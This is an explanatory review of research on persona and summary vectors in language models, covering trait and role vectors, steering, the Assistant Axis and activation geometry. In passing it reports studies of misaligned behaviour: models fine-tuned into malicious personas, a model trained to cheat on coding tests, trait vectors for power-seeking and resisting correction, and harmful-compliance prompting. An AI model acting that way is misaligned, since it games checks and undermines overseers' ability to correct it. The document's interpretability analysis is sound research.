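# Compact internal representations of persona and context in language models

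## What a persona is inside a language model, and what a single vector would have to capture

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write their replies one piece at a time. A model's persona is the character it speaks and acts as, which shows in its traits, values, style and the identity it claims. A chat model's default persona is a helpful assistant. A few lines of instruction can change that persona to a pirate or a strict examiner, and further training can make such a change last.

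A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, or vectors. The vector it computes for one piece of text at one stage of processing is an activation. Because activations are vectors, researchers can average them, compare them and add them together. Several groups have asked whether one vector, or a few, can represent a persona, or even the whole context, meaning all the text available to the model when it produces the next piece. A vector used this way is a summary vector. With a good one, a developer could check which character a model was about to play before it wrote anything, and could correct it by adding a vector to the model's activations.

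### Why one model can play many characters

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model has no default persona. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a simple example. A base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training data. If the label "User" comes before the question and the label "Assistant" comes after it, the same model answers correctly, because the most likely continuation is now what an assistant would write.

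To predict text well, a language model also has to predict the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the example of a base model completing a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to account for what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It has to do the same kind of modeling for the people behind a politician's speech or a forum thread. A base model therefore learns to simulate many characters, and on this view post-training, a later stage of training, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

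*The persona selection model* states this formally in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is then evidence that shifts weight towards the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples favour a malicious Assistant.

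If this is right, a summary vector has to represent more than a single character, because post-training still leaves a distribution over characters, which the text of a conversation narrows further. A model told that it is a doctor may still be kind or brusque, and the first sentences of its reply may settle which. A vector averaged over many replies would capture only the mean of that distribution.

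Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across contexts, or that a model always stays in character. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user said they would flip a coin to choose its task, with heads for a dice problem and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically stayed near even odds across many variants of the test. So the Assistant's preferences can shape text that is not in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues also caution that representations that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, most research on persona vectors will find familiar character traits partly because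 those are the ones researchers can recognize.

### Three ways to induce a persona

The simplest way to give a model a persona is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to have three open-weight models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle.

In-context examples do the same by demonstration. Before post-training was routine, developers could get a passable assistant from a base model by showing it conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt with fourteen such conversations. Conversely, a prompt full of examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests can make a chat model comply with the next harmful request.

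Fine-tuning trains a model further on a chosen set of examples, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its computation. The resulting persona can extend far beyond the examples. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names may answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and say that the United States has 38 states.

For a summary vector, the important difference is where the persona comes from at run time. A system prompt or a set of examples stays in the context as text, which the model can draw on at every step of its reply. After fine-tuning, the persona comes from the altered weights, which shape the activations at every token. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which system prompts, examples and training data all shifted the same trait directions. This hints that one vector might capture a persona from any of these sources, though two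 personas can agree on a few traits and differ elsewhere.

### From system prompt to first reply token

Suppose a system prompt tells a model that it is a retired lighthouse keeper of few words, and a user asks whether to buy a boat. Software first uses a chat template to join the prompt and the question into one string. The template adds markers that show where the user's text begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts, and the number of markers varies by model (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). The software then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

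The model converts each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The vector at a token's position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately.

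At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token. The key indexes the kind of information at that position, and the value carries the information. The model also computes a query for each token, compares it with the keys of earlier tokens, and adds the values from the best-matching positions to the token's residual stream in proportion to the match. Information only moves forward, so the model can use what it read about the lighthouse keeper when it processes the later words about the boat, but not the reverse.

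The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) likens the cache to working memory because the cache determines which information later tokens can access.

The last token before the reply is usually part of the template. As its vector passes through the layers, it collects information from the tokens about the keeper and the boat. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps "No", and adds it to the text. The new token gets its own residual stream, and the process repeats.

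### Why the last token before the reply is a natural place to look

The end-of-context activation is the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) states that the model predicts the first answer token from this final prompt token, and every later one from a token of the answer. Any effect the lighthouse keeper persona has on the first answer token, "No", must therefore pass through this position.

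Some evidence suggests that the position holds information about more than the first word of the reply. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations from which eight models, four of them instruction-tuned, produced their first reply token. They trained probes, small networks that read a property from activations, to predict features of the whole reply: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, and the answer the model would give after explaining itself. The probes beat chance on all of these and kept some accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. When the researchers applied probes at later points in a reply, accuracy dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end.

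I would not read too much into the word "planning".

A request for a recipe tends to get a longer answer than a yes-or-no question, so a probe could predict length from the kind of request alone. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that models plan over a shorter range, because it found that the computation before output mainly encoded a plan for the next few tokens. Dong and colleagues also did not include a persona among the features they tested.

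Work that swaps parts of the cache also points to the last prompt token. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gives a model keys and values that it did not compute and tests which token positions carry a fine-tuned behaviour. The system-prompt tokens and template tokens matter too, which suggests that the last token does not carry the behaviour alone.

### Why it may fall short

Once the reply is under way, the model no longer depends on the end-of-context activation for information about the lighthouse keeper. It computes new queries at the token "No", and these link directly to the keys and values of the system prompt. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links for the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B, each carrying 128 numbers.

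Models do attend back to their prompts as they write. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked the share of attention that LLaMA2-7B gave to its system prompt. The share stayed almost constant within a turn, so the model was still attending to the prompt late in a reply. It fell markedly across turns, as the model's adherence to its instructions weakened. This is only a correlation, and a later review of such drift, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), still treats fading attention as a hypothesis about the cause. For personas specifically, Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, found that a vector at the last prompt token accounts well for the next step, but that longer output in character relies on attention back to the persona text.

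The choice of layer makes this harder. At the top layer, the last token's vector fully determines the probabilities of the first reply token, so a single vector is a perfect summary for that token. But no layer remains above it to pass a change on to later positions. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* proves that an intervention on the prompt's activations at that depth can directly affect only the first prediction. It can still affect later tokens indirectly if it changes the first one. A vector from a middle layer can influence later tokens through the keys and values that higher layers compute from it, but it is incomplete because those layers will add to it.

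### One vector against the whole cache

In Qwen3-8B, a persona prompt of 200 tokens leaves 3,600 times as many numbers in the cache as one residual vector holds. According to the configuration published by Alibaba's Qwen team, the model has 36 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer caches 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers, per token. That makes 73,728 numbers per token across all layers, and 14,745,600 for the whole prompt.

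Much of this is redundant. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that the keys and values at a layer follow from the residual vector that enters it, by fixed arithmetic. They recomputed them in six models of up to 4 billion parameters and got exactly the cached numbers, except for the keys in layers with sliding-window attention, which Qwen3-8B does not use. One can therefore store a single residual vector per token in place of the cache. The saving is

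$$\rho = \frac{2\,L\,n_{\mathrm{kv}}\,d_{\mathrm{head}}}{d_{\mathrm{hidden}}} = \frac{2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128}{4096} = 18,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ the number of keys per layer and token, $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ the length of each key, and $d_{\mathrm{hidden}}$ the width of the residual stream.

The 200-token prompt still needs 200 residual vectors, or 819,200 numbers, rather than one vector. The residual vectors at a given layer can also be used to compute the keys and values only for that layer and the layers above it. Rebuilding the whole cache therefore requires the vectors that enter the first layer, which are the prompt's tokens in numerical form, so an exact summary of the persona prompt is the prompt itself.

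A one-vector summary may still be possible despite these counts. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 17 bits and specifying all 200 takes about 3,400. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A persona also contains less information than its prompt, since the lighthouse keeper should stay terse even if the prompt is reworded. However, the architecture doesn't force a model to pack the persona into one position when later tokens can still attend to the original text, and it doesn't equip those tokens to unpack it. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do so anyway.

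### Four claims that need different evidence

"The model's persona is a vector" can mean at least four things.

The weakest claim is that the persona is readable, meaning that an observer can tell from the vector which character the model is playing. A probe or a projection, which measures how far an activation lies along a chosen direction, can support this. A common problem is that the probe may have learned to detect the word "lighthouse" rather than the persona. Testing it on prompts with different wording, or on personas conveyed through examples, helps rule this out. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. Dong and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that models' activations encode more than the models actively use.

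A vector is predictive if it forecasts the model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to build it. The evidence is a correlation between the vector and what the model does next, and the vector should forecast this better than a person could by reading the prompt. The correlation doesn't show that the vector causes the behaviour, because the prompt could affect the vector and the reply separately.

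To show that a vector is causally effective, researchers have to intervene. In steering they add a vector $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model generates, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

In patching, researchers replace an activation in one run with the activation from another. If behaviour changes as expected, and random vectors of the same size do not have the same effect, researchers can use the vector to control that behaviour. The model may not ordinarily use the vector, though, because a strong intervention can produce a character through computations that no prompt would trigger.

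The most demanding claim is that the vector can replace the context. Testing this means deleting the persona text, supplying the vector, and comparing the replies with those under the full prompt. One measure of the difference is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The comparison has to cover long replies and varied questions, because the first reply token is easy to match.

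*The Assistant Axis* gives evidence for the first three claims but not the last. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the default persona from the roles their models played. A model's position along it predicted drift out of character, and pushing activations away from the Assistant end made models more likely to identify as someone else. But in their test of how readily models take on a role, a system prompt naming the role stayed in the context throughout, so the test did not show whether the vector could replace the prompt.

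## How summary vectors are extracted

Extracting a summary vector requires choosing which text to run through the model, where to record activations, and how to reduce the recordings to one or a few vectors. These choices affect what the vector can represent. For example, if the model is playing a lighthouse keeper, an activation from the last token before his reply reflects the preceding text about him, while an average over his reply also reflects the words he used.

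### Origins in steering vectors

Researchers were subtracting vectors to isolate concepts before chat models existed. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In 2023 several groups applied the same kind of subtraction to the activations of large language models. Turner and colleagues used the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts to steer it without changing its weights, a method called activation addition. Zou and colleagues found directions for high-level concepts such as honesty, in work they called representation engineering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tests a version of their method that takes the difference for each pair of contrasting samples and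 keeps the first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the differences.

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced the same year, averages the differences instead. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses this method to build vectors for the Big Five personality traits from 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. It records the activation at the last token of each sentence, subtracts within each pair, averages the 200 differences and scales the result to length 1. The model reads these sentences rather than writing them, so the vector captures how it represents a trait it reads about, which may differ from how it represents a trait it is acting out.

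### Trait vectors from contrasting prompts

Chen and colleagues (2025) had the model act out the trait and automated the rest of the process. According to Lambert, their method needs only a trait's name and a plain description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy.

1. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it.
2. The target model answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
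3. At a chosen layer $\ell$, researchers average the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each reply, which gives one vector $a_\ell^{(i)}$ for reply $i$.
4. They subtract the mean for the trait-suppressing replies, $S^-$, from the mean for the trait-exhibiting replies, $S^+$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}.$$

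The result is a trait vector. Many papers call it a persona vector, although it stands for one trait and a persona has many.

Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, explain that the method averages across tokens because a persona shows in a reply as a whole, so no single token can represent it. They explain that it uses subtraction because two replies to the same question should differ only in how they express the persona, so subtracting one from the other cancels the rest. However, some subject matter will survive the subtraction, since a malicious answer to a question about money may discuss theft where a kind one discusses saving.

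Several papers reuse this recipe. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses five pairs of system prompts written by Claude Haiku 3.5 and collects 400 replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It rates how strongly each reply shows the trait, then keeps replies to the trait-eliciting prompts that score above 50 and replies to the suppressing prompts that score below 50. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, use five variants of each instruction and 20 questions, and also require each reply to score at least 50 out of 100 for coherence from a judge model. The choice of model to write the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) compared vectors built from several models' prompts on LLaMA-3-8B and found that larger prompt-writing models brought only small gains.

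Wu and Henriksson's trait vector for "evil" runs from good to evil, and neither end is the default persona, so a low projection may indicate unusually virtuous behaviour rather than ordinary behaviour. *Neural Transparency* records activations while the system prompt is still in the context. The reply tokens can therefore attend to the instruction, and the resulting vector may reflect being told to have a trait as well as having it.

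### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers instead of thousands. It answers two questions under a trait-eliciting prompt and the same two under a trait-suppressing prompt, and averaging over the tokens of each reply gives

$$a_1^+ = (4, 9, 5), \quad a_2^+ = (2, 11, 3), \qquad a_1^- = (0, 9, 1), \quad a_2^- = (0, 11, -1).$$

The mean with the trait is $(3, 10, 4)$ and the mean without it is $(0, 10, 0)$, so the trait vector is

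$$v = (3, 10, 4) - (0, 10, 0) = (3, 0, 4).$$

The second number in each activation depends on the question, not the trait, so it cancels. The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 0^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the unit direction is $\hat v = v/5 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$.

Now take a new activation, $h = (2, 10, 1)$. Its projection is

$$h \cdot \hat v = 2 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.$$

The mean with the trait projects to 5 and the mean without it to 0, so the new activation lies two-fifths of the way towards the trait.

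Steering at strength 2 gives $h + 2v = (8, 10, 9)$, which projects to 12, far beyond the projection of any reply that showed the trait. At the same strength, the unit direction gives $(3.2, 10, 2.6)$, which projects to 4, below the trait mean. Steering strengths from different papers can therefore be compared only if the vectors have similar lengths. Wu and Henriksson add the raw mean difference at strength 2, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tries strengths from 0 to 2.5. Lu and colleagues scale their steering vectors to the average length of the activations at the layer.

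Filtering can also distort the vector. If the judge rejects only the fourth reply in the example, the mean without the trait becomes $(0, 9, 1)$ and the vector becomes $(3, 1, 3)$. The second number no longer cancels, so part of the vector now represents the question. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a pair of replies only if the trait-eliciting one scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

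### Role vectors

Computing a trait vector requires contrasting the trait with its opposite, but roles such as pirate or oracle have no opposite. Lu and colleagues instead averaged the model's activations as it played each of 275 roles. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the roles and wrote five system prompts for each. It also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Combining the prompts and questions gave 1,200 replies per role.

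A judge model sorted the replies into three groups. In some the model fully played the role, in others it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified as an AI, and in the rest it did not play the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and kept the other two apart, provided that a group had at least ten replies. One role could thus yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Each role vector is the mean activation over all reply tokens, usually at the middle layer:

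$$m_r = \frac{1}{|S_r|}\sum_{i \in S_r} a_\ell^{(i)},$$

where $S_r$ is the set of replies that passed the filter.

The default persona got the same treatment. The model answered the 240 questions once with no system prompt and four times with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the mean of these activations minus the mean of the $R$ fully role-playing vectors:

$$v_{\mathrm{axis}} = m_{\mathrm{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} m_r.$$

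The choice of roles affects the axis. Lu and colleagues' list includes ghosts, swarms and leviathans, and a list of only office workers would produce a different average role.

### Prefix vectors

Role vectors are expensive, at 330,000 replies per model before filtering. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, generate no replies at all. They put a fixed system prompt before each of 10,000 texts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and record the activation at the final input token. For a prefix $s$, meaning the system prompt and the template tokens that come before the user's text $x_i$, the prefix vector at layer $\ell$ is

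$$\mu_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(s, x_i), \qquad N = 10{,}000.$$

The texts are varied enough that their subject matter should average out, leaving the effect of the prefix. The method needs no trait description or judge, and it works for any system prompt, including a string of random characters, which Zhao and colleagues also tried. However, it doesn't check whether the model would adopt the persona, so a model that ignores the instruction still yields a prefix vector.

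Zhao and colleagues use these vectors to measure how far a persona lies from the default one. They take the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and average it over a band of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

$$d(s, s_\emptyset) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \bigl[\,1 - \cos\bigl(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $s_\emptyset$ is the prefix with no added system prompt.

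These distances can be tiny; a prompt for a nerdy, playful mentor was only 0.022 from the default. A likely reason is that both vectors are raw means, so they share whatever is common to web text and to the last template token. In the worked example, the two means differ clearly only in the first and third numbers, and the shared 10 raises their cosine to 0.89. Subtraction removes the shared part and makes the persona easier to see, but it also discards the persona's location in activation space, which matters when replacing one whole activation with another. A raw mean keeps the location, but its size and direction may have little to do with the persona.

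### Separating the persona from the task

A prompt usually asks for a character and a task together, and the two may affect each other. A poet reviewing software may not be the sum of a poet and a software review. Xu measures this with four prompts. The baseline persona is "a thoughtful person" and the baseline task is giving advice on a difficult decision. One prompt uses both baselines ($BB$), one changes only the persona ($XB$), one changes only the task ($BY$), and one changes both ($XY$). The activations from the four prompts give

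$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB},$$

$$\mathrm{Inter} = h_{XY} - h_{XB} - h_{BY} + h_{BB}.$$

$\Delta_X$ is the persona effect and $\Delta_Y$ is the task effect. The interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting both, and it is zero if the two effects add. Xu records activations at the last prompt token and at the first two tokens of the reply. For the reply tokens, he follows every version of the prompt with the same text, which the model wrote under the full persona-and-task prompt, so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison.

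The other recipes average over many questions, which blends any interaction between persona and question into the persona's vector. This is harmless if a persona shifts the activations in much the same way for every question, but otherwise the average may not match the shift for any single question. Xu's recipe exposes the interaction but does no averaging, so each $\Delta_X$ also depends on the exact wording of the prompts and on the choice of baseline.

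### Trained probes and sparse autoencoders

A difference of means gives one direction, and a persona may need more. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, look for the others with a series of probes. They run 350 mathematics problems through a model with and without a persona instruction, for example to use emoji, and average the activations over all the input tokens. A logistic classifier then learns a direction $w$ that best separates the two groups. They remove that direction from every activation with the matrix

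$$P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until the classifiers do no better than chance. In the worked example, removing $\hat v$ from $(2, 10, 1)$ leaves $(0.8, 10, -0.6)$, which has a projection of zero.

The procedure returned 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These counts may overstate how many aspects an emoji persona has. The classifiers may partly be detecting the instruction's words, and with a few hundred samples and 4,096 dimensions in Llama, some directions may separate the groups by chance. The removal is also incomplete, since a nonlinear classifier could still tell the two groups apart 73 to 79% of the time in Llama, depending on the persona.

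Another approach is to train the steering vector. Wicaksana and colleagues test a method from Cao and colleagues (2024) that freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the added vector. Training makes replies with the trait more probable than they are in the unsteered model, and replies without it less probable. For a random half of the batches, the method flips the vector's sign and swaps the preferred and dispreferred replies, so that adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. Each persona needs its own training run. Training optimizes only the vector's effect on the output, so the vector need not resemble the activations that a persona prompt produces.

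Sparse autoencoders start without a trait in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a small number of components, or features, out of a very large stock:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$, its strength, is zero for nearly all features at any one token. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained one with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They wanted to know which features account for the malicious character that the model can acquire when fine-tuned on bad advice.

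Wang and colleagues ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average strength had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned replies while leaving at most 10% of replies incoherent. They interpreted the features only after this, by reading the texts that activated them most. This method can therefore find a persona that nobody thought to describe, but only if the autoencoder has a feature for it. It also needs a model that already shows the behaviour. Because the ten features were selected for their steering effect, a strong effect on the same prompts is partly a result of the selection.

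### Before the reply or during it

The last prompt token allows the cleanest comparison between personas. It is usually the same template token under every persona, so any difference in its activation must come from the context. However, each prompt provides only one such activation, and a vector built from it may partly represent the first word of the reply, such as "Arr" or "Certainly".

Reply tokens give hundreds of activations per answer, and a judge can confirm that the persona appeared. But averaging them mixes the character with its vocabulary and the topics it brought up. *Neural Transparency* averages within each reply before averaging across replies, which at least stops long replies from dominating.

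In direct comparisons, the best way to choose or combine token positions varies. Malik and ElSherief got stronger control of their emoji persona from an average over the whole input than from the last token or the instruction's tokens alone. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also found averaging better for steering a model between languages, and attributes this to punctuation and other incidental effects of position at the end of a sequence. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which classifies sentences about companies, the last token worked best for environmental topics, while taking each vector component's largest value across all tokens worked best for social and governance topics. Only the first comparison involves a persona, and it covers one persona at one layer.

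"The last token" is ambiguous because a chat template puts several tokens between the user's text and the reply. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared four of them. Vectors for moods succeeded about 73% of the time when taken from the marker that opens the assistant's header, and 99% when taken from the marker that closes it, two tokens later. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* notes that the best position can also vary between models because their templates differ.

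Some researchers extract a vector at one token position and use it at another. Lambert explains that, to forecast a trait, researchers project the activation at the last prompt token onto a vector averaged from reply tokens. This assumes that the direction has the same meaning before the reply as during it.

### Choosing the layer

Most papers use a layer near the middle. Wu and Henriksson use one layer per model for all traits, at about half the model's depth, and *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28. Chen and colleagues test the layers and select the one with the strongest steering effect.

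*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) shows that such a test is worthwhile, because a layer where a trait is easy to read can be a poor place to change it. The paper first shortlists layers by how well the projection at the final prompt token separates trait prompts from their counterparts. It then subtracts twice the trait vector at each shortlisted layer and has a judge score the replies. For sycophancy in Llama, layer 15 ranked first in the screening, but layer 16 did best in the second test, where the subtraction cut the judge's score from 100 to about 57. For hallucination in Gemma, the projections at layer 42 separated the prompts perfectly, but the subtraction lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

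Zhao and colleagues use a band of middle layers, 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that early layers mostly represent the surface form of the prefix and that late layers specialise in predicting the next token. To check this, they took a Qwen model they had fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those of the original model. Replacing the activations of the assistant's header at layer 16 reduced cheating from 72% to 46%, while replacements in the early or late layers did not reduce it. They average distances over the band rather than the vectors themselves, so they don't have to assume that a direction means the same thing in different layers.

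Any fixed choice of layer may be a compromise. Wicaksana and colleagues tracked how closely each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct aligned with two trait vectors, one for seeking power and one for resisting correction, as the unsteered model wrote a reply. Alignment peaked at very different depths for the two traits, and the peaks moved as the reply went on. They illustrate this with only one prompt, and the Gemma result suggests that alignment is not the same as susceptibility to steering. But if the pattern is common, a vector from one layer will suit some traits and some parts of a reply better than others.

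## Evidence from geometry: how personas are arranged in activation space

Researchers can compare the positions of vectors for several hundred characters. Each persona would need its own vector if the vectors were scattered evenly in all directions. But if they lie close to a line or a plane, a few numbers could locate any character the model plays, including the default persona.

### A map of 275 roles

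Lu and colleagues made such a map for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using the role vectors described in the previous section. Some of the 275 roles yielded two vectors, so each model had more vectors than roles.

Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean from these vectors and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If the first few directions, called components, account for most of the variance, a few numbers can describe each point with little loss of information.

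| Model | Role vectors | Components holding 70% of the variance between roles | The same for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The last column comes from a second run with 240 traits, such as "acerbic" and "methodical", in place of roles.

These numbers are small, although Llama's roles need almost five times as many components as Gemma's, and it is unclear why. The 70% threshold is also a choice, and the other 30% may include whatever distinguishes a lawyer from a judge.

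### Only the first component is much the same in every model

Each model has its own activation space, so a direction in Gemma can't be compared directly with one in Qwen. Instead, Lu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each component and every role vector, called the role's loading on that component. They then correlated the loadings between models.

The correlation on the first component was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie at one end of this component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

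The models agree less on the second and third components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers and procrastinators, and the two models' loadings correlate at 0.89. In Gemma, it runs from chefs and bartenders to synthesizers and theorists, and its correlation with the other two models is below 0.61. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to either. Lu and colleagues named the components from the roles at their ends, and they put question marks after their names for the third.

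Traits gave more consistent results, with correlations between models of at least 0.70 on each of the first three components. The first component again seems to separate traits developers want in an assistant (calm, methodical, conscientious) from traits they discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

### The default persona and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues then measured the default persona's position on each component as a fraction of the range between the two most extreme roles. On the first component, it was 0.03 from one end. On the next nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so it was not extreme on those. Four of the five prompts for the default persona were neutral system prompts, so its position isn't just an effect of leaving the system prompt out.

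This result led to the Assistant Axis, defined as the direction from the mean of the fully role-playing vectors to the mean activation of the default persona. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 means that about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component, and the rest lies along other directions in which the default persona differs from the average role.

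The default persona lies towards one end of the Assistant Axis by construction, because any two means define a line between them. Its position along the first component is an empirical finding, because that component is computed from the role vectors alone. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size, the default persona did not fall at either end of the first component, so Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models. That is sensible for anyone who needs a usable vector, but the method would return an "Assistant Axis" even for a model whose personas were not organised along such an axis.

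The sample may also be biased in a way that enlarges the first component. Qwen's 463 vectors come from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed two vectors, one of them from replies in which the model played the role while still calling itself an AI. For Llama, at least 102 roles did. Because the judge model sorted the replies this way, the analysis includes many pairs that differ in how much of the assistant remains. Repeating the analysis with only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much this affects the first component.

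The default persona also differs slightly across the three models. It is close to the generalist role in all of them, but its closest traits are calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and strategic, patient and diplomatic in Llama.

### The same components in a base model

Lu and colleagues also computed role vectors for the base model from which Google trained the Gemma 2 27B chat model. The first three components of these vectors had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the corresponding components from the chat model, and the default persona again fell at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main differences between personas probably come from pre-training. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects among characters the base model has already learned.

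However, Lu and colleagues recorded the base model's activations while it processed replies written by the chat model, not text it had generated itself. The result shows that the base model distinguishes text in the voice of a ghost from text in the voice of a consultant in much the same way as the chat model does. It doesn't show that the base model would arrange characters in text it generated like this, or that it has a default persona to place among them.

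The two vectors for any one role had a cosine above 0.99. This is less impressive than it sounds because raw means contain whatever is common to all replies, as the prefix vectors in the previous section did, which pushes every cosine towards 1.

If processing the text is enough to produce nearly the same components, the chat model's components may describe kinds of writing as much as states of the writer.

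### Why the components explain so little of ordinary replies

The figure of 70% is easy to misread, because it concerns differences between roles after averaging over many replies. The variance of individual replies has two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{between roles}} + \Sigma_{\text{within roles}}.$$

Averaging removes most of the second part, which includes everything that changes when the same character answers a different question.

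Lu and colleagues also measured how much the components of persona space explain without this averaging, using 18,777 assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the replies. They do not specify whether these percentages cover all of the several hundred components or only the leading ones, which matters because explaining a fifth of the variance would be much more striking with four components than with four hundred.

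These variance figures, a fifth to a third, don't measure how much of a model's behavior persona accounts for. Variance measures how far activations move, and a small movement in one direction can change the output more than a large movement in another. The model probably wrote most of these replies in its default persona, so differences in persona should contribute little to their variance. Even 19.4% is therefore high, and some of it may come from topic and tone. For example, a reply about a spreadsheet may lie closer to the consultant personas than a love poem does, even though the model wrote both in the same persona.

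Keeping only an activation's coordinates in persona space would lose 66 to 81% of the variation between ordinary replies, including much of what the user asked about. At best, these coordinates can summarize the character, and the rest of the context would have to come from elsewhere.
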